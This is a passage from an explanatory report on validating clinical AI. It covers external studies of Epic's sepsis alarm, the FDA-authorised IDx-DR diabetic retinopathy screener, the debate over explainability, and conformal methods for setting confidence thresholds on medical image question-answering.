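Software outside the laboratory can influence treatment just as strongly. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a sepsis alarm in 2018. Every 15 minutes the software calculates a risk score from the patient's record and alerts staff if the score passes a threshold. CLIA does not apply to the software because it analyses records, not samples. Hundreds of hospitals switched it on with no duty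 comparable to the one in section 493.1253.

Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested the alarm on their own hospital's patients. Their 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. With the threshold at a score of 6, the alarm flagged 6,971 stays, including only 843 of those with sepsis. It missed the other 1,709, or 67%.

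About 12% of the alarm's flags were correct. Many of those were of limited use because doctors were already treating the patient. The alarm identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays it flagged.

At Michigan, the alarm's AUC was 0.63, compared with Epic's figure of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. On Epic's figures, the alarm would rank about 80 out of 100 such pairs correctly. At Michigan it would rank 63 correctly, compared with 50 for random guessing.

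Epic and Michigan got different results mostly because they measured different things, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an account from the University of Michigan's health policy institute, IHPI. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It had also timed the start of sepsis from a clinician's response, such as ordering antibiotics. A model developed in this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis. Michigan used clinical criteria and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients. Epic had validated the alarm, but not for its most valuable use, which would be to warn clinicians of sepsis they had not yet recognised.

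The original alarm also performed poorly outside Michigan. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined three studies of it, covering 922,754 patients. The pooled AUC was 0.65, and individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic's index for predicting patient deterioration came close to the company's own figure, with a pooled AUC of 0.79 against 0.80. Its index of the need for end-of-life care fell further short, at 0.76 against 0.89.

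According to Vaidya, Epic responded that the review mostly covered its first-generation models and that it already advises customers to validate models locally. Because this is only advice, a hospital could switch on the alarm and test it later or not at all, whereas a laboratory cannot lawfully report results from a new analyser until it has checked the supplier's claims itself.

### The revised alarm

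Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can tune it with their own past records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. Both versions ran on the same patients, and the new one did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to these results this time. The researchers learned Epic's figures in a Microsoft Teams meeting, whereas a laboratory can read a test's figures in its package leaflet.

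Two other studies, both in Massachusetts health systems, ran the new version and recorded its scores without showing them to clinicians. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a tuned version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested an untuned version at three Tufts Medicine hospitals.

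| Study | Encounters | Tuned locally | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The share of cases caught depends on the threshold, and each team chose a different one, so the last two columns can't be used to rank the three results. They show that even the better model is wrong about most of the patients it flags. It can still be useful for a nurse to check eight patients to find one with sepsis, if each check is quick and treatment is urgent.

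The 60% in the first row excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour. Wong and colleagues left them out because the new version gives unreliable scores in that hour if no blood count is available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alarm caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there in advance.

The method of counting makes an even larger difference. All the AUCs in the table are calculated with each encounter as one case. For patients who developed sepsis, the Tufts study used the highest score in the eight hours beforehand. For other patients, it used the highest score at any time. Tuttle and colleagues argue that this overstates the model's performance, partly because it ignores false alerts earlier in a septic patient's stay. They also tested the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each one. The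 AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

Hour-by-hour results were better at Mass General Brigham, where the AUC was 0.84 over the same eight-hour period. Local tuning may explain part of the gap. The Tufts team also averaged separate AUCs for each hour after admission, which may have given the model less credit for using the fact that most sepsis starts early. The analysis counts an alert nine hours before sepsis as false, although such an alert could have led a nurse to watch the patient more closely.

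Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for some hours to spare staff. When the Tufts team simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUC dropped to 0.53. An early false alert could suppress a later, well-timed one. So a hospital that validates the score and then changes how alerts reach staff has not tested the alarm it actually uses.

If a hospital retrains the alarm on its own records, Epic's figures no longer apply to it, even if the retraining improves it. Similarly, a supplier's figures no longer apply to a test that a laboratory has modified.

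### Why performance differs between hospitals

The alarm's performance varies between hospitals partly because their patients differ. One study that Patel and colleagues included covered nine hospitals in the same network, all using the same original alarm. The AUCs were 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common (12% of stays), and 0.72 at both of the hospitals where it was least common (4% to 5%). Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the alarm also did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Such patients often have abnormal blood tests and vital signs without having sepsis, which makes them harder to distinguish from patients who have it.

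The opposite happens when a hospital has many patients who are obviously well. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. The revised alarm had an AUC of 0.89 overall, but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The 0.75 is more relevant to doctors on the wards, because the 0.89 includes many easy comparisons, such as between a patient with a sprained ankle and one with pneumonia and falling blood pressure.

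A hospital with a higher AUC also does not necessarily have a larger share of correct alerts. In the study by Wong and colleagues, MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, and 20% of its alerts were correct at the threshold that caught 60% of cases. Oregon Health & Science University had an AUC of 0.85, but 26% of its alerts were correct, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

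A model's measured accuracy also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues compared the same scores with three common definitions, one from researchers, one for judging hospital quality and one for public health surveillance. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, and the share of patients counted as having sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%. A supplier and a hospital could therefore disagree about a model's accuracy even if both calculated it correctly.

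Hospitals also record data at different speeds. If a hospital takes blood from every emergency patient on arrival, the revised alarm can use a blood count within the first hour, but a crowded hospital may not have one by then. The same result may also mean something slightly different at another hospital. ADLM explains that two laboratory methods can give different numbers for the same substance even when each is accurate by its own standard. A model that learned a cut-off from one method may therefore misclassify patients whose laboratory uses another.

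The timing of events can also inflate the results. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a test for lactate, a substance that rises when tissues are short of oxygen, the order itself is already a clue. When Dutta and colleagues repeated their analysis using only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Excluding scores from after the first antibiotic order made no difference. It is hard to tell from these results how much warning the alarm adds to what doctors already suspect, but it clearly adds less than an AUC of 0.89 implies.

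Finally, an alert can be counted as correct partly because of how a doctor responds to it. The alert may prompt the doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and the usual research definition of sepsis takes those orders as evidence of infection. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since the alerts were live at their four sites. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version went live, which suggests that the effect was small. Silent tests avoid the problem, but the four health systems already depended on an alarm and could not switch it off.

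Performance does not always vary this much. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested a different model, developed by Duke Health, in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. Only by testing the model on its own patients did Summa learn that the AUC stayed between about 0.91 and 0.96 at all four sites.

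### After the software goes live

Few hospitals have anything like a laboratory's daily controls for their AI. In a national sample of US hospitals, 58.1% monitored their models after introducing them in 2024, and most of those did not continuously check for changes in performance, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. About 47% did not evaluate accuracy at that stage.

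A review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use found that none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the software after launch, although nearly all had involved clinicians in development and testing. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) concludes that human oversight ends after launch. The finding does not establish this, because a hospital may have an oversight committee that its researchers never mention, especially in a paper about accuracy, and 12 studies cover a small part of the AI in use. Still, if the researchers had thought such oversight important to their results, at least some of them would probably have described it.

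*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* retrospectively applied a checklist to two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service, with similar results. Data protection and purchasing were relatively complete at launch, while local validation, staff training, and plans for monitoring or stopping the software were less so. The researchers did not formally check whether different assessors would give the same scores.

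Hospitals that want to improve their checks have little guidance. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 relevant sources. A third were opinion pieces or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it contained little advice on which measures or statistical methods to use.

Some monitoring is simple. A hospital can count alerts each day, and a sudden halving may mean that blood results have stopped reaching the software. It can also run a fixed set of invented patients through the system each morning, much like control samples. Neither check would reveal that opening a cancer ward had made the alarm less accurate. To detect that, someone has to find out which patients developed sepsis and compare them with the alerts, which takes weeks or months.

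The usefulness of alerts needs watching as well as their accuracy. The radiologist Judy Wawira Gichoya told Albert that a model used at Emory University to alert doctors to bleeding in the brain often flagged inpatients who had just had brain surgery. Blood is expected in these patients, so the alerts could be correct without giving doctors new information, and doctors largely ignored them.

### Hospitals that are too small to test alone

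A duty to verify AI would be hard for small hospitals to meet. Verifying a potassium analyser takes a set of samples and some staff time, and the manufacturer often helps. Verifying a sepsis alarm means extracting months of records, deciding who had sepsis and when, and analysing the results, and many rural hospitals employ nobody who does this work.

Small hospitals also have few sepsis cases. The Mass General Brigham study included two critical access hospitals, which are small and usually rural. They had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months, or about 50 each. If an alarm caught 60% of 50 cases, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. A test of that size would probably reveal that an alarm misses two-thirds of cases, as the original did at Michigan, but it couldn't detect a decline from 60% to 50%. Under the sepsis definition used to judge hospital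 quality, the two hospitals had only 19 cases together.

Small hospitals can reduce this burden by sharing it. Mass General Brigham ran a single evaluation for all nine of its hospitals and reported the results separately for academic, community and critical access hospitals. The College of American Pathologists has offered its accreditation and proficiency-testing services to evaluate and monitor AI tools. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, has proposed independent laboratories to test models for hospitals. Singh suggested more open-source models, which outsiders can test without the supplier's cooperation.

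A shared laboratory could find major faults before hundreds of hospitals switched on a model, and the original alarm would probably have failed its tests. The laboratory could not check how each hospital had connected the software to its records. Proficiency testing could check some of these connections if an outside body sent every hospital the same invented patient records and compared the scores. Hospitals that had tuned the model would get different scores for legitimate reasons, so the organisers would need to judge each hospital against the right answers rather than the average.

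The hospital would still have to choose its own threshold. Wong and colleagues studied four health systems and found that the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan, 29 in Oregon, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, its alarm would have caught fewer cases, and no central test of the software would have revealed the mistake.

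## Automated eye screening and the certification of an opaque model

A sepsis alert goes to a nurse or doctor who can examine the patient. With the eye-screening system IDx-DR, which its maker Digital Diagnostics now calls LumineticsCore, staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's retina, and the software determines whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist without a specialist reviewing the photographs first. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image.

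### The task and the reference standard

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is the main cause of blindness in working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, but Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, report that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend. Many patients would therefore go unscreened without an automated reading.

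The software determines only whether a patient has more than mild retinopathy. In the trial, this meant level 35 or above on a standard severity scale, or diabetic macular oedema (swelling in the central part of the retina), in at least one eye. Patients who meet this definition need closer follow-up and perhaps treatment, while the rest need a check once a year.

To count the software's errors, the researchers needed a more dependable reading of each eye, which testers call the *reference standard*. This came from a reading centre in Wisconsin that grades eye images for drug trials. Expert photographers took wide-angle stereo photographs, which covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's images, and measured the thickness of the retina with a scan. Three experienced readers then graded the photographs without knowing the software's results, and the majority decided.

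A weaker reference standard can make the same software look much better. A nearly identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory study, but the experts there had graded the same photographs as the software, so disease outside the frame did not count as a miss. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024) compared two standards in a trial of a later version, reported in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. They found a sensitivity of 97.3% per eye when the Wisconsin readers graded the software's photographs, and 79.6% when they graded wide-angle photographs and thickness scans. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that, for one group of Dutch patients, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% under one grading scheme and 68% under another. When a clinic compares two products, a difference in sensitivity may therefore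 come from the reference standards used to test them.

### The trial behind the authorisation

IDx, as the company was then called, paid for the trial and designed it with input from the FDA. The company locked the software before the trial, and an outside firm denied it access to the software and the results until the trial ended. Between January and July 2017, ten primary care sites enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training, so the trial tested the procedure that clinics would use.

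The study had both a software result and a Wisconsin grade for 819 patients. The software flagged 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the other 621. These counts give a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. Partway through, the researchers began seeking out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough disease. The main published figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model that corrects the specificity for this change in recruitment.

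The system met the thresholds the researchers had set in advance, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%. The trial's formal statistical test used lower thresholds, 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity, and ruled out true values that low. The FDA therefore had good evidence that the system finds more than 75% of cases, with a best estimate of 87%.

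Whether missing 13% of cases is acceptable depends partly on the alternative. In three earlier studies that used the same severity scale, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. Acceptability also depends on which cases the software misses. In the trial, it flagged every patient at level 43 or above, including all 16 with the most advanced form of the disease, but missed three of the 19 patients whose thickness scans showed swelling at the very centre of the retina.

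Another 33 patients had a Wisconsin grade but no result because the software rejected their photographs, so 96.1% of patients had a usable result. Ten of the 33 had more than mild retinopathy, and the sensitivity figure excludes them. If a clinic refers everyone without a result, 88% of patients with disease are referred to a specialist, and 86% of those without it avoid an unnecessary referral.

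According to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, the agency also required a description of the algorithm, a hazard analysis, a training programme for operators, and accuracy figures with confidence intervals from realistic conditions of use. It did not require the software to give a reason for each result.

The company also tested consistency by photographing 24 patients ten times each, with three operators and two cameras. For 23 of them the software gave the same answer every time. This consistency weakens the FDA's reasoning that, because retinopathy progresses slowly, a later screening can find a case that the first one missed. If misses were random, two screenings would find 98% of cases. But software this consistent will probably miss the same eye again until the disease has visibly changed, so two screenings would probably find fewer than 98%.

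### What a negative result is worth

A patient with a negative result may want to know how likely it is to be right. This is the *negative predictive value*, and it depends on how common the disease is (the prevalence) as well as on the software:

negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − prevalence) ÷ [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence]

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients with software that has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%. In the IDx-DR trial, about 24% of patients had more than mild retinopathy. At that prevalence, 240 of the 1,000 have it, and the software misses 31 of them. It correctly clears 692 of the other 760, so 692 of its 723 negative results (95.7%) are right.

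In a trial of a rival system, only about 12% of patients had more than mild retinopathy. Among 1,000 patients at that prevalence, the software would miss 16 of the 120 with the condition and correctly clear 801 of the 880 without it, so 98% of its negative results would be right.

A test that cleared everybody would be right 76% of the time at the higher prevalence and 88% at the lower one, so a high negative predictive value is weak evidence of a good test when the disease is rare. The share of flags that are correct falls from 75% to 57% at the lower prevalence. The example assumes that sensitivity stays the same, but it may be lower at a clinic where most cases are close to the dividing line.

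### The checks that stay with the clinic

The clinic's checks resemble a pharmacist's. Staff confirm that the patient is an adult with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. They should also ask about blurred vision and floaters, because the trial excluded people with persistent symptoms of this kind. They must use an authorised camera, and the 2018 authorisation covered only the Topcon NW400.

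The software checks focus, exposure and field of view, and prompts the operator when a photograph needs to be retaken. In the trial, operators who failed three times used drops to widen the patient's pupils and then tried again. Nearly a quarter of patients needed the drops.

According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, a positive result comes with an instruction to refer the patient to an eye care professional, and a negative result with an instruction to rescreen in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to give a result, the patient needs a repeat test or a referral, since the cause, such as a cataract, may itself need treatment.

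Staff also have to explain that the software looks for only one disease. In the trial, it did not flag six of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma.

### Results since 2018

The trial's figures apply to its whole procedure, including retakes and dilating drops. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) tested the system without either on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. Only 63.4% of patients got a result, including 32% of those with pupils narrower than 3 millimetres.

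Image quality also depended on the operator. One nurse failed to get a full set of images from 16% of patients and another from 3%. A medical student started with 47% of image sets unreadable and had none by the fourth day, but the rate rose to 19% after more than six months without practice. Operators at a clinic that screens a few patients a month may never get enough practice to keep this rate low.

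The German version sorts patients into four grades of severity. The grades it gave were higher than the examining ophthalmologist's in 41% of patients and lower in 4.8%. Some of the higher grades may be correct, because a single ophthalmologist examined each patient and could have missed mild disease. But the software also graded 43.6% of patients higher than an ophthalmologist did from the same photographs. The study included patients with known retinopathy and some whom staff photographed with another camera, so it shows what happens when a hospital changes the procedure and does not contradict the American trial.

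*Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* found a similar tendency. IDx-DR flagged 332 of 758 patients, including 141 of the 142 who needed referral, so more than half of its flags were wrong.

Newer products compete on convenience. The later version of IDx-DR, tested in the 2024 trial, used a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye. AEYE-DS, from AEYE Health, also needs one image per eye. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of AEYE-DS, all with similar results. The largest appears here beside the two trials of IDx-DR.

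| Trial | Camera | Patients with disease | Sensitivity | Specificity | Usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018 | Desktop | 198 | 87.2% | 90.7% | 96.1% |
| Abràmoff and colleagues, 2024 | Handheld | 221 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 95.8% |
| Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, 2026 | Desktop | 57 | 93.0% | 91.4% | 99.1% |

AEYE-DS had a higher measured sensitivity than IDx-DR, but the estimate is based on only 57 cases, of which it found 53, and its confidence interval of 83% to 97% includes IDx-DR's figure. The second of the three AEYE-DS trials used patients from the first, so the two are not fully independent. People at each supplier led the research on its product.

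The handheld version of IDx-DR is less sensitive than the original. Its developers argue that it will still find more disease overall if clinics use it at least 1.07 times as widely, which is the ratio of the two sensitivities. That argument is reasonable for a health system, but it matters less to a patient who could have had the more sensitive test.

Independent comparisons are rarer. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and Owen (2025) tested commercial systems on 1.2 million images from a diverse screening programme in north-east London. The researchers invited 25 companies and eight accepted, according to AOP's *UK researchers test performance of AI algorithms* (2025). The eight companies' systems had high sensitivity for the more serious grades of disease. The 17 companies that declined may have had less to gain from a public test, so the results may overstate how well products across the market perform.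 Even so, testing every product on the same images removes the problem of different reference standards.

An AI system can produce a high share of usable results because it accepts photographs too readily. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a public health programme in India where one system accepted 99.5% of eyes, including 46 of the 50 that human graders could not grade. The system also found only nine of 34 eyes with macular oedema. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Google's system rejected 20.9% of photographs, while human graders rejected 13.1%. Rejecting too many creates extra referrals, but the clinic knows which eyes still need a result.

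### Liability and updates

The English obstetricians who discussed AI reading of heartbeat traces expected to be blamed for its errors. The manufacturer of IDx-DR, however, accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this "an innovative but exceptional arrangement". The arrangement makes sense because a family doctor cannot check the reading, while the manufacturer can improve the software and insure against its mistakes.

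Such a contract determines who pays for a wrong reading. It is unlikely to protect a clinic that screens an ineligible patient or never sends the referral, and it does not by itself stop a patient from suing the clinic. It gives the manufacturer a reason to keep errors rare, but it is not evidence that errors are rare.

The 2018 authorisation applied to one version of the software. The FDA required a protocol that specifies how large a change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For a change of that size, the company must submit a 510(k) comparing the new version with one already on the market. 510k Database lists an IDx-DR submission that the FDA cleared in June 2021 after 181 days. Innolitics describes another, for version 2.3, which the company compared with version 2.0 on sensitivity, specificity and the share of patients with a usable result.

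A *predetermined change control plan* can avoid this wait. In it, the supplier describes the changes it intends to make, the tests each new version must pass, and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the supplier can release versions that fit it without a new submission. A plan for an eye-screening system might allow retraining on more images, provided that the new version reaches a set sensitivity and specificity on patients whose images were not used to develop it. Such a plan would not cover adding detection of glaucoma. The record of the 2021 IDx-DR submission lists no authorised plan.

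These plans shift the FDA's attention from each version to the tests that all versions must pass, so the tests have to stay demanding. If a supplier tests every version on the same 800 patients and keeps the one that does best, it will gradually select software that suits those 800. Fresh test cases prevent this, but they cost money because experts have to grade each one.

### Whether proven reliability is enough

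IDx-DR is less opaque to its makers than many image-reading systems are to theirs. It has separate detectors for particular signs of disease, such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their outputs. But the code is not public and the clinic receives only the final result, so a doctor who acts on it is relying on the system's measured performance.

The philosopher Alex London defends this kind of reliance. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) quotes his argument that medicine often works without knowing causes, and that careful testing is frequently a better guide than theory. Doctors prescribe lithium for mood disorders although nobody fully understands how it works. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because in theory removing more tissue would prevent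 recurrence, but trials showed that it did not. If a clinic chooses a less accurate test because it can explain the results, some patients will suffer avoidable harm.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly argue that people can be justified in trusting an opaque algorithm if it has passed suitable tests, stays reliable when conditions vary, has a good record in use and fits expert knowledge. They add that even after a reliable diagnosis, deciding what to do next depends on professional judgement and the patient's values.

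Critics object that the average result of a trial can hide failures in particular groups. The 2018 trial found no significant effect of race or sex on sensitivity, but only 12 of its 819 patients were Asian, and perhaps three of them had the disease, which is too few to measure sensitivity. In the 2024 trial, the difference in specificity between men and women had a p-value of 0.057, meaning that a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if there were no real difference. Abràmoff and colleagues correctly count this as no significant difference, but that falls well short of showing that the software works equally well for both. Larger tests would help more here than explanations of individual results.

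Unlike most drugs, a model may work much less well at the next hospital, as the sepsis alarm did, which also weakens the comparison with medicines. One critic quoted in the review cites a retinopathy model that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen reply that explanations do not solve this, since a model can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. In the handheld trial, the software missed 14 of 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, mostly because the damage lay outside the photograph, and the Wisconsin readers missed the same 14 when they saw only those photographs. This supports Blackman and Veerapen, because explaining how the software read a photograph could not have revealed damage outside it.

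A different objection is that patients deserve reasons, however accurate the software may be. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that doctors who cannot explain a diagnosis or treatment recommendation fail to respect their patients and may care for them less effectively. Patients are less likely to deny an upsetting diagnosis if they understand it, and more likely to tolerate a treatment's side effects if they understand the treatment. On this view, the lithium comparison fails because the doctor still knows why this patient should take lithium, even if nobody knows how it works. Chan would allow opaque AI when the doctor can confirm its answer independently or when the patient is in desperate circumstances.

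A family doctor who uses IDx-DR usually meets neither condition. But the objection is weaker for a referral than for a diagnosis that leads straight to treatment. A patient with a positive result goes to a specialist, who can examine the eye and explain what is wrong. A patient with a negative result gets no explanation of why that particular eye passed, but the clinic can give the patient a reason to rely on the result by saying how often negative results are right and what the test does not cover.

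Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend towards one. They conclude that clinical AI need not be explainable when a clinician weighs its output with other evidence. They make an exception for opaque systems that act autonomously, because patients should be able to understand and challenge decisions about their care. On its face, that exception covers IDx-DR. However, a patient who doubts a negative result can ask for an ordinary eye examination, which is much easier than contesting, for example, an algorithm's refusal of a scarce treatment.

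One of their arguments against requiring explanations is too strong. They reason that explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model can never beat the best model overall. That is true, but clinics choose among existing products, where an explainable model may be just as accurate.

The need for explanations also depends on what people do with the output. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes opaque software in Denmark that listened to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised more cases than the human dispatchers, and sooner. Yet in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cases than those who did not. Nobody has established why, though lack of trust is a plausible reason. Eye clinics avoid this problem because their staff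 follow the result, but those staff also cannot stop a wrong one. Experiments are needed to test whether explanations help clinicians catch errors.

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* proposes treating clinical AI as a measuring instrument, which offers a way to supervise a model without seeing inside it. It recommends testing a system on reference cases before use and at intervals afterwards, watching for drift, and stating the uncertainty of the system's outputs, which some statistical methods attempt to do for individual results. It also recommends giving a system more freedom to act only as evidence builds up, with continued supervision even at the highest level. The framework is untested and leaves open how much error is acceptable.

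Eye screening already has a good reference standard and a test of repeatability. A group of clinics could add regular recalibration by sending 200 patients with negative results for a full specialist examination each year. If the software performed as it did in the 2018 trial, about nine of them would have more than mild retinopathy. If 20 had it, the clinics would have good reason to stop relying on negative results until someone found the cause.

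## Statistical guarantees for individual answers

The trial of IDx-DR certified a whole device for one yes-or-no question. Other medical AI answers many kinds of question, some much harder than others, so a single accuracy figure is less useful. Such a system could answer only when it is confident enough and leave the rest to a person. A hospital would then want to know how many answers it could accept without review while keeping errors below a chosen limit. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (*Adapt or Calibrate?*, 2026) tested this with models that answer questions about medical images.

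### Setting a threshold

The hospital collects questions like those it expects in use and has experts record the right answers. It runs the model on these *calibration cases* and marks each answer right or wrong. Each answer also gets a confidence score, which can come from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, from asking the model whether its answer is correct, or from a *probe*, a small program trained to predict errors from the model's internal activity.

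The hospital then chooses a threshold. In use, the system gives only the answers that reach the threshold and sends the other questions to a clinician. A lower threshold saves more work but lets more errors through. For example, the system might have answered 80 calibration questions and got 4 wrong with a threshold of 0.9, but answered 150 and got 18 wrong with a threshold of 0.7.

A guarantee needs a safety margin because a threshold can do well on the calibration cases by chance, which makes the error rate on those cases a poor guide by itself. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose thresholds with an observed error rate of at most 20%, the rate on new questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 tests. With a fixed threshold of 0.8, which needs no local labels, the error rate exceeded 20% in 12 of 28 tests, and in one of these, 72% of the accepted answers were wrong.

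### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give one standard way to calculate the margin. Each case has a *loss* between 0 and 1. Here the loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer, and 0 if it gives a right answer or none. With n calibration cases, the hospital can accept a threshold if

(n ÷ (n + 1)) × observed average loss + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ tolerance

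and it uses the lowest threshold that passes.

With 199 cases and a tolerance of 5%, a system that makes k errors has an observed average loss of k ÷ 199, and the left side becomes (k + 1) ÷ 200. This is at most 5% when k is 9 or less, so the rule allows up to nine errors.

The rule works because the next patient's question can be treated as the 200th case. If all 200 come from the same source in no particular order, the new question is equally likely to be any of them. So if at most 10 of the 200 are errors, the chance that the new one is an error is at most 10 in 200, or 5%. Whether the system will get the new question wrong is not yet known, so the rule counts it as an error and allows at most nine among the other 199.

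The margin is small when there are many cases. With 199 cases, the rule allows nine errors, the same number as simply requiring an observed error rate of at most 5%. With 200 cases, the rule still allows nine, while the simpler requirement allows ten. With fewer than 19 cases, even a perfect record isn't enough for a 5% tolerance.

This bound applies to the error rate across all questions, including those the system declines to answer. If the threshold lets through 60 of the 199 answers and nine are wrong, 15% of the answers a doctor sees are wrong. The doctor will probably care more about that rate than about the rate across all questions.

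The formula does not work for the error rate among accepted answers, because its proof requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. If the system answers ten questions and gets one wrong, a stricter threshold that removes one correct answer raises the error rate from 10% to 11%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a version for this case with an extra error term. The term depends on how many places removing a single case can move the threshold in the ranking of cases by confidence. With 199 cases and a 5% tolerance, if the largest such move averaged two places, the guarantee would weaken from 5% to 6.9%.

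### The guarantee in the medical image study

Khanmohammadi and colleagues use a different method, Learn-then-Test, which bounds the error rate among accepted answers only. For each of 100 candidate thresholds, it uses the observed errors to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. It then chooses the lowest threshold whose upper limit is within the tolerance. Testing 100 thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so each test is 100 times as strict as it would be for a single threshold. The hospital can then be at least 95% confident that the chosen threshold keeps the error rate within the tolerance.

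Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee, because its 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have collected. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on software that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with a 10% tolerance for the share of polyp missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%.

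Learn-then-Test's stronger guarantee requires more data. Under the study's formula for a single model, even a threshold that lets through no errors needs 39 accepted calibration answers to pass at a 20% tolerance, 82 at 10% and 168 at 5%. Each error let through raises the number of answers needed.

### Models, data and results

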